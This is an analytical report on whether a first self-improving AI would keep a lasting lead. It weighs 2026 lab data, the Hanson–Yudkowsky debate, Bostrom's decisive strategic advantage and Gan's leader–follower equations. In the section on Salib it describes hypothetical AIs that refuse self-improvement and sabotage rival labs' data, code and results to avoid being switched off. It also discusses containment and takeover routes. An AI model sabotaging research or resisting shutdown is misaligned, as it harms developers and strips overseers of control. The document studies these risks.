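# Would a first self-improving AI be followed by others? How the capability would spread, and the chance that only one actor succeeds

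## What the question asks and where AI research stands

A self-improving AI is an AI system that does enough of the research on its own successors to speed up AI progress noticeably. Researchers and engineers build today's leading models, then use them to write code, run experiments and look for errors. If a model speeds up its team, the next, better model arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work, so the model after that arrives sooner too. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes AI progress accelerate sharply.

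If one laboratory builds a self-improving AI, other laboratories and governments may build one too, and how soon they do so affects how much power the first laboratory gains. In the extreme case, it would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. It might then impose what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. States might also form a singleton by agreement.

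### The feedback loop and its degrees

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running them on many machines at once, and analysing the results. AI can take over parts of each. Its improvements to the software make the next system more capable, and that system then produces further improvements. Copies of an artificial researcher can work in parallel around the clock, as long as there is compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and use AI models). In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought puts the number of top human researchers behind the biggest advances in the "double digits". A company with an artificial researcher of that quality might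 run thousands or millions of copies.

However, more researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, argued in the same article that automating the research effort would not by itself drive enormous gains, since ideas still need testing on scarce chips. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose AI makes 80% of a 100-day project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% as it was. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the automated part took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 5. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck once Claude was producing much more of it.

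The loop therefore comes in degrees. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company and rates the automation of each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5. At level 1 AI is an occasional convenience. At level 2 it "assists" by speeding up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything, as with an ordinary coding assistant. At level 3 it "collaborates" by doing large pieces under close direction, while the person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

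Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which is the top of that scale. The threshold for a self-improving AI is lower and less exact. A system that never got past level 3 or 4 would qualify if it noticeably sped up its developer's progress. Epoch AI says an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation.

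### Trying, succeeding, and succeeding in time

The statement that others would follow combines three claims: that others would try, that they would succeed, and that they would succeed in time to matter. The leader is the project that is ahead, and a follower is any project that tries to reach the same capability later. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it.

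Suppose laboratory A builds a self-improving AI in January, and laboratory B, which has been working on the same thing, builds one in July. In May, A's government uses what the system has produced to secure a military position that no rival can undo. B has succeeded too late to affect that outcome, but July may have been soon enough for B's shareholders, who mainly care about keeping customers. Whether a second actor succeeds in time therefore depends on the outcome in question.

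A short lag can also mean a wide capability gap, which is how much more capable the leader's system is at a given moment. If B retraces A's path with a lag *L*, and *C*(*t*) is A's capability at time *t*, then B's capability at that time is *C*(*t* − *L*) and the gap is *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*). At the ordinary pace of progress, a lag of six months is a gap of half a year's progress. If A's system has doubled A's pace throughout those six months, the gap is a year's worth of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace it is five years' worth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts open models four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. Lags like this one, measured in recent years, do not show how far behind in capability a follower would be once the loop was running.

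A follower might reach the same result by independent discovery, without learning it from the leader. The other routes are forms of diffusion, in which knowledge or capability passes from the leader to followers. The leader may publish its methods or release an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run with enough compute (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training). Staff may leave or talk, passing on algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building models that are better or cheaper to build, and tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that come with practice and are hard to write down. A follower may also train its own model on the answers of the leader's stronger one, which is called distillation, or steal the leader's weights. Theft would matter more here than with most technologies, because a thief with enough compute could use the stolen model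 to help develop its successor.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Two companies have published detailed figures on how much of their research AI now does. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks) were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work in its research organisation for every day of human work. This ratio measures activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to trail it. Agents still needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. OpenAI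 is aiming for a more demanding goal, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a July note from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

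Claude still falls short in judging what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course, gave Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 others, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The upward trend is probably real, but it does not show that a model can choose directions as well as a researcher does.

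In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an index that applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's internal work records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The method is a prototype, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveats that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes.

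The best evidence on speed comes from an outside organization, METR, which spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The central result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is a simple share of the extra speed, AI assistance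 alone would have raised the growth rate to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

Lorica notes that the estimate of 1.9 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had judged a similar Anthropic staff survey to be little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also removed from the public text most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some acceleration from AI seems well supported, but a doubling is much less certain, and readers outside the company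 have to take part of the case on trust.

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious, but they were moving in the same direction. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company denied in its August risk report that its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the September system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from a later card for a Haiku model. Including further unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that by November Anthropic was telling prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress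 must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

By the looser standard, a noticeable speed-up, a self-improving AI arguably exists already. But a laboratory that works at twice its old speed year after year is not undergoing an intelligence explosion, which requires research to keep accelerating. For that, each gain in capability must speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is conditional on the acceleration compounding in this way. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which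 is the part one would most want to check. Experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was even before these figures existed, at a July 2025 workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The organisers still judged the possibility serious enough to prepare for.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating their research, and in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary counts Anthropic among several companies pursuing recursive self-improvement. Google appears to be doing the same. TechSpot reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. Anthropic's conduct is also consistent with expecting others to follow. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up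 "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

It is therefore close to an observed fact that others would try, at least among the leading American companies. The 2026 figures are little help in judging whether they would succeed in time. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and the share of code written by AI does not show whether progress at Google or OpenAI has sped up by a tenth or doubled. One project might still pull away if its acceleration compounds sooner than the others'. But the assumption that one project would reach the capability while nobody else is close needs its own evidence, and people who have thought about the matter have long disagreed over whether to expect one project or many.

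## The arguments for one project and for many

The main positions in this disagreement date from before any AI system could do useful research. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, mostly in late 2008, over whether one self-improving AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but they disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside a single system or across an economy of many AIs, firms and people trading with one another.

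### Yudkowsky's case for a single runaway project

Evolution built the human brain, and people have used their brains to build science and technology, but neither process has changed its own machinery much. People today think with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would break this pattern, because each improvement would be made to the system that looks for the next one. He compared the old pattern to pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so that the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed instead rose in proportion to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially.

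Whether the loop runs away depends on a threshold that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. One improvement leads to *k* more, then *k*², and so on, for a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*), so at *k* = 0.5 the AI stalls after the equivalent of two improvements. At *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements. When the rounds are quick, growth can be fast even if *k* is barely above 1. In a nuclear chain reaction with *k* = 1.0006, for example, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI either to stall or to pull far ahead within weeks or hours, and thought it unlikely that progress would settle at a pace people could follow.

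The argument is weakest in assuming that *k* stays above 1. Hanson objected that researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each one is harder to find than the last. Business plans often forecast explosive growth too, and very few ventures achieve it. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had produced the human brain under roughly constant pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step. He also thought that many of the diminishing returns in an economy come from taxes, poor incentives and the difficulty of running large organisations, which would not slow a single mind. Neither had a measurement of *k* for AI research.

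Even a fast loop would not leave one project alone if rivals could adopt each improvement as it appeared. Yudkowsky argued that they could not, based on the state of AI in 2008, when every project that hoped to build a general AI had its own design. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would form different internal concepts of it, in effect in different languages. Even AIs with identical source code would need a purpose-built language to trade what they had learned. Selling a code improvement to an AI with a different design would be harder still.

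He added that an AI able to understand another system's improvement and rebuild it in its own design can already do AI research, so it should have started improving itself by then. Before that point, when sharing could still keep the projects level, the AIs would be too limited to share. But this argument leaves out the engineers, who can read a rival's paper and rebuild the idea themselves. Many improvements have spread that way.

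Yudkowsky also considered that he might be wrong about sharing, and that a whole community of AIs might improve together. He thought people would be no safer in that case, because a human brain cannot install the upgrades that the AIs trade with each other. On this view, many projects prevent one developer from dominating the others but do nothing to keep humans in charge.

### Hanson's case for shared growth

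Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. An investor would want strong evidence before believing such a plan, and Hanson thought the story of a lone AI taking over needed the same kind of evidence.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could provide tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project. Most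 tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, because what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Better software helped Engelbart's programmers but did not change their brains. This distinguishes Engelbart's case from a fully automated AI project, but much less clearly from today's laboratories, where AI does a growing share of the work and people still choose the direction.

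Hanson also wrote that the best competitor ends up further ahead of the second best when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when the first to arrive can seize a resource and defend it easily. The gap is smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they depend on one another for supplies, since a supplier gains when its customer wins. He thought the transitions to farming and industry had left a much smaller gap between winners and losers than some earlier transitions, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. He therefore expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide, unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those between farming or industrial societies. Their main disagreement is probably about whether that exception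 applies.

### How their side-predictions have fared

Hanson's prediction about sharing has held up better. He expected AI designs to converge, as designs in most technologies do after an early period of variety. Nearly all leading systems are now neural networks, and most are based on a single design called the transformer. Improvements to the transformer help with text, speech and images, and rivals can adopt them.

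Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about learned content. Engineers can merge some models by averaging their weights, but the models generally need to share a starting point and their early training, and separate companies mostly train their large models from scratch. A follower can still train on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation, but this is slower and transfers less than copying the model's internal concepts would.

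He was most clearly wrong about compute. He thought algorithms mattered far more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Progress since 2012 has instead come with enormous growth in compute. This makes it less likely that a small group working in secret will overtake everyone else. It also limits how far Hanson's kind of sharing can go, since a firm that has read every paper still cannot build a leading model without the chips.

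Hanson also made mistakes. He saw promise in Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, which language models now far outperform. He also thought that brain emulations, made by scanning a human brain in detail and running the result on a computer, were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first. Yudkowsky predicted that a system able to do one demanding job, such as biology research, could also learn many others. He understood Hanson to expect many specialised AIs instead, and today's general-purpose models fit Yudkowsky's prediction better.

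Other predictions are hard to score. The transformer is a simple idea with very large effects, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but turning it into useful products took many small refinements, as Hanson would expect. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated culture, but AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games.

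Yudkowsky also said in advance that it would count against his view "to some degree" if researchers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability while the AI contributed little to its own improvement. He thought this unlikely, but much of the progress up to 2025 looks like that. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic also falls between a stall and an explosion. He more firmly ruled out an AI that kept improving smoothly well beyond the level of a very smart human without ever entering runaway self-improvement, and that prediction remains untested.

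The record thus supports Hanson's view that improvements spread. But most of it comes from years when AI researchers published freely, which is part of why he was right. That reason would no longer apply to a leader that hid its methods.

### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) recast the dispute as a comparison between the length of the takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the time lag between the leading project and the next. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if the gap in capability is big enough, and a faster takeoff makes the gap bigger. In Bostrom's historical examples the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead.

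If the follower is four months behind and the takeoff lasts three days, the leader finishes almost four months before the follower starts. Being very competent, or even knowing exactly what has happened, doesn't help the follower unless it can copy the finished system or the leader chooses not to act.

If the takeoff lasts six months, the two overlap, and the follower is two months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. Bostrom points out that the projects can still be unequal, because even a short lag can leave a wide capability gap when progress is accelerating. But six months is also long enough for a government to notice and step in, or for a rival to steal the system, which makes this the least predictable of the cases.

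If the takeoff lasts twenty years, a four-month lead hardly matters. Several projects go through the takeoff side by side while customers, regulators and armies adjust. To become the only winner, a project would have to keep lengthening its lead year after year, for example by buying up the chips or persuading a government to restrict its rivals.

The comparison depends on which moment counts as winning. Strategically, the important moment is when the leader could stop everyone else, and this might come well before the end of a long takeoff. A system that could disable a rival's data centres would be enough, even if superintelligence were still years away.

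A follower's options also depend on how quickly it can switch approaches. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code would not run it as soon as it noticed the leader running it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. Those delays could last as long as a takeoff of weeks, but they would hardly affect one of several years.

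Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed an opposing view to the same page, thought the scenario required an unusual jump in productivity. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The team would also usually do better to sell or lease its technology than to hoard it, since the value of a technology grows with the scale of its use.

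One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world to dominate it, because it could pursue a narrower goal, such as outmatching the world's armies, or steal what it needed. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than those armies, and that a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources unpunished. He saw one realistic route to sudden dominance. If AI research itself abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could hold 90% of the resources that mattered.

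His argument is somewhat weaker now that the leading companies' budgets have grown so much. By the same proportion, a project that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold gain, which is still large but much less extreme than a 10,000-fold one.

Grace adds that a very capable AI does not give anyone a strategic advantage if its developer sells versions of it to many organisations, each with its own aims, because power would remain divided among them. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use that advantage to form a singleton, so the outcome may depend partly on whether people still control the leading system when it gains that advantage.

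### Sotala's conditions for a single AI

Kaj Sotala, blogging as xuenay (2016), listed circumstances that would leave the world with one AI, or a small number, for a while. The decisive insight might be so hard to find that competitors would take a long time to reach it if its discoverer kept it secret. AI might need so much hardware that few organisations could afford to run it. Regulation might allow only authorised groups to develop it, which would be easier if chips came from a few factories that governments could supervise. Or the takeoff might be so short that the first AI to cross some threshold would dominate the rest. Sotala thought a lone leader was unlikely to stay alone, given how fierce the competition already was.

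Expensive hardware and regulation could each keep the number of projects small, but neither would limit it to one unless a single firm outbid all the others or a regulator licensed only one project. A secret insight could also leave only one project, and Sotala himself asked how often that had happened outside niche fields. OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating their research by broadly similar means, which suggests that getting this far required no rare insight, though a later stage might still require one.

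His most useful observation is that containing the first dangerous AI gives other projects time to build their own. Suppose the first project successfully contains its AI by cutting it off from the outside world and limiting what it can do. That AI is not taking over anything or suppressing rivals, so the other projects can catch up, and each then has to contain its own system. If ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Competition may also raise that 5%, since a developer that accepts a slower or weaker AI for safety risks losing to one that does not. The leader's containment therefore provides time but no lasting safety, unless somebody uses that time to restrain the followers or make their systems safe as well.

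### Kokotajlo's gradual takeoff with one winner

By the late 2010s, many people who worried about AI had come to expect a takeoff more like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, rather than an overnight explosion. They often assumed it would have many participants. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted this picture of takeoff but disputed that assumption, putting the chance that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

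He first claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. His example was Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. If history runs ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead is 0.3 to 3 years, which a modern project could plausibly build up.

To show how, he imagined projects that each make innovations and decide whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all published innovations plus its own hoard, so the one with the largest hoard always has the most to work with, even if the others together innovate much faster.

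An invented example shows how much this requires. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 innovations a year, while the leader makes 6 a year and hides them all. After five years the leader has 530 and everyone else has 500. At 100 a year, the others need 0.3 years to catch up, so the lead is just at the lower end of Kokotajlo's range. To be three years ahead after five years, the leader would have to make 60 a year, more than half as many as the rest of the world. This calculation assumes that nobody else finds the hidden innovations independently, which favours the leader. It also ignores that a project with more innovations might make new ones faster, which would widen the gap.

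The hoard also has to be kept secret and funded. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while technology sped up enormously, because the spies and institutions would still be human. AI companies had already gone years without a profit, and DeepMind was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

The strongest reply was that a firm that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research, whereas a firm that hoards it has only its backers' money. In an ordinary economy, investors can fund the hoarder for five years. But if AI is making the economy grow very fast, anyone rich enough to fund the leading project this year may be poor in three years compared with the firms that sold. Kokotajlo largely accepted that the hoarder's lead would shrink along with its relative funding, though he thought it would still know more than anyone else.

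A company can get around the problem by selling the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government can get around it by taxing the whole booming economy and putting the money into a secret project of its own. AI companies already earn much of their income by selling access, so the reply is weaker than it looked in 2019, although selling access leaves a company open to distillation.

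Another objection was that the thirty-year figure comes from countries that were already a large part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double roughly seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that conquerors can start very small, citing the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés, who ruled Mexico within about three years of landing with a tiny force. But the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases the population had no immunity to, so the case is poor evidence of what superior technology can do alone.

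Another critic pointed out that the German army of 1939 could not have run on the fuel, steel and munitions that the world produced in 1910. Its tanks would have won every battle until their supplies ran out. The same applies to an AI project that knows how to build better weapons or factories but has to get the materials and machinery from a world that lacks them.

Faster progress might also hurt the follower. Thirty years was enough time to understand a stolen industrial process, but four months may be too short to learn to use stolen code as well as the people who wrote it. Others thought that learning would speed up too, in which case the shorter time would not help the leader.

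Kokotajlo later wrote that the original argument contained a big mistake, though one reviewer thought its core claim survived the correction. The argument still seems to support the modest claim that a gradual takeoff does not guarantee many winners, because a moderate lead can matter a great deal when everything is moving fast. The historical comparison is too loose to support a figure like 30%.

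### Whether an AI might decline to improve itself

All of these arguments assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, or at least would not resist. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions this. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the familiar worry that people may create an AI more capable than themselves whose goals conflict with theirs. An AI that designs a more capable successor faces the same danger. (When he writes of an AI's fears and reasons, he means only that the system would act as if it had them.)

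Salib argues that the AI could not reliably give the successor its own goals, because training often produces goals that differ from the ones the trainer rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took one key, in an environment with more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key, including those it could not use. An AI's goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret, so the AI, like its human makers, could not dependably copy them into a successor.

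Whether AIs would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which they gain three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving AI, and aligning a successor (making its goals match those of its creator). Salib expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument that a powerful AI might be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, if the AIs could influence it.

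Salib acknowledges that the safeguard is weaker if people can build another AI that does not hold back. He thinks the first self-improving AIs could coordinate on restraint more easily than people do, since there would be few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. But he also thinks people would probably keep building capable systems. They might create a superintelligence without help from a self-improving AI, or produce so many capable AIs that the agreement among them breaks down.

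He answers that the AIs might also obstruct human research. They could corrupt a laboratory's data, put bugs in its code, damage its hardware or produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends. They would have their own motive to do this, because developers tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive. But it would work only if the AIs could reach every serious project, including secret ones, and either go undetected or be impossible to stop. AIs that could do that would already have much of the power that the safeguard was meant to deny them.

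The argument also covers less than its title suggests. Salib exempts narrow systems that have no model of their own goals and that people use as tools to improve AI, and he calls building such tools a serious danger. Claude and OpenAI's agents are broader than that, but they too work on their successors under human direction, and no reports so far suggest that refusals have slowed this work. If one did refuse, its developer could retrain it or use another model. If the developer could do neither, and only the leading AI refused, the leader would stop improving while its followers caught up, as in Sotala's case of successful containment.

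## What mathematical models of a leader and a follower show

Bostrom's comparison treats the follower's lag as a fixed number of months. A real lag depends on how much research the follower can do by itself and how much it learns from the leader, and both can change during the takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models these two sources of progress with equations. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model mainly to study how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, but the equations also describe a race with no agreement.

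### The leader's progress and the follower's

Gan measures capability on an index, *F*. At 0 a system can automate machine-learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader moves along the index at the pace

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(x × K)

Here *K* is the leader's compute, which doubles every six months. Gan sets *x*, the share of that compute used to make better models, at one half. The square root represents diminishing returns, so quadrupling the research compute only doubles the pace. The term 10^F represents the feedback loop. It rises from 1 at the start of the index to 10 at the end, where the same compute produces progress ten times as fast. Gan chooses the constant θ so that the takeoff lasts 18 months.

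Over those 18 months compute grows eightfold, which raises the pace by a further factor of about 2.8. By the end, the leader is therefore advancing about 28 times as fast as it was at the start. It takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the index and 3 to cover the second.

The follower has its own position on the index, *F*_B, and its own equation:

dF_B/dt = a × 2^(t/12) × 10^F_B + δ × (F − F_B)

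The first term is the follower's own research. Like the leader's, it speeds up as compute grows over time (*t*, in months) and as the follower's models improve, but the follower's constant *a* can be much smaller. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap to the leader each month. The follower therefore learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, and nothing once it has caught up.

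In the main scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader, at −0.058 on the index, a little short of automating machine-learning engineering. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its initial lag, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows and the follower must close the rest through its own slow research.

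A follower like this struggles to get ahead. The leader can keep its lead indefinitely by putting just under 1% of its compute into research. In one of Gan's cases, the leader stops for 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader still reaches 1 first, at month 39.6, because the follower has no one to learn from once it is ahead, and the leader restarts with three more years' worth of chips.

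### Where the 81% comes from

These numbers are all assumptions, not measurements. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are based on *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group put the American lead over China at about four to eight months and guessed that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gave the 18-month takeoff only "for the sake of example". Gan likewise calls the numbers a scenario, not estimates of what any country can do.

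The 81% follows from the two inputs, and a simplified version of the model shows how. Suppose the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, and the gap is *G* when the leader halts. Let *u* = δ*G*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. The gap closes after (1/δ) × ln(1 + *u*) months. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

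(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With a catch-up time of 12 months and a lag of 6, this must equal 2, so *u* is about 3.9 and diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81%. The simplified share would be 94% with a lag of 4 months and 58% with a lag of 8. Both lags are within the AI Futures Project's own range, so the 81% is no more reliable than a rough guess about what would happen after an American halt.

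The guess also implies that the follower's own research only equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute, which seems low for a country only six months behind. A rival with more capacity would catch up sooner with a leader that had halted.

Gan modelled stronger followers, all with the same six-month lag. When diffusion supplies 41% of the initial progress, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. A follower that learns nothing from the leader can keep pace with half the leader's compute, catching up in 6 months. With as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than its lag because it makes the remaining progress with more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

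### How a short lag becomes a large gap

The leader's equation has an exact solution. With Gan's values, the leader's position after *t* months is

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

A delayed copy of the leader would do everything the leader does exactly six months later, so its position at month *t* would be *F*(*t* − 6).

| Month | Leader | Delayed copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.058 | 0.058 |
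| 6 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.706 |

The gap grows from about 0.06 to about 0.71 even though the lag stays the same. Most of the growth comes at the end, since the leader gains as much in its last month as it did in its first eleven. How much the gap grows depends on how much better models speed up research. If they did not speed it up at all, and the leader still took 18 months because its compute was growing, the same copy would start 0.16 behind and end 0.45 behind.

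*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI research is automated, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The delayed copy fits the claim about a growing gap, but it also reaches 1 at month 24, six months after the leader, unless something stops it. The lead is insurmountable only if the leader can do something decisive during those six months, or if further increases in the index keep giving the leader new advantages.

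How far behind a follower finishes depends heavily on its own research. The followers in the next table all start six months behind. Gan calculated the catch-up times of 12, 6 and 4.4 months, and the other figures come from solving the same equations with the same values. The last column assumes that any existing diffusion continues after the leader reaches 1, but that the leader does not otherwise help or hinder the follower.

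| Follower | Months to catch a leader that halts at the start | Position when the leader reaches 1 | Months after the leader that it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main follower | 12 | 0.36 | 9 to 10 |
| The same follower with no diffusion | 20 | −0.01 | 31 |
| Half the leader's compute, no diffusion (the delayed copy) | 6 | 0.29 | 6 |
| The leader's compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

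If the leader could block diffusion completely, a follower with little research capacity would still be just short of the starting point when the leader finished, and would finish about two and a half years after it. Partial secrecy would delay this follower much less. Halving the monthly rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

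Secrecy achieves very little against a follower with as much compute as the leader. Even though that follower learns nothing from the leader, it finishes less than two months later. But it is still 0.39 behind on the index when the leader finishes, because progress on the index is so fast in the final weeks.

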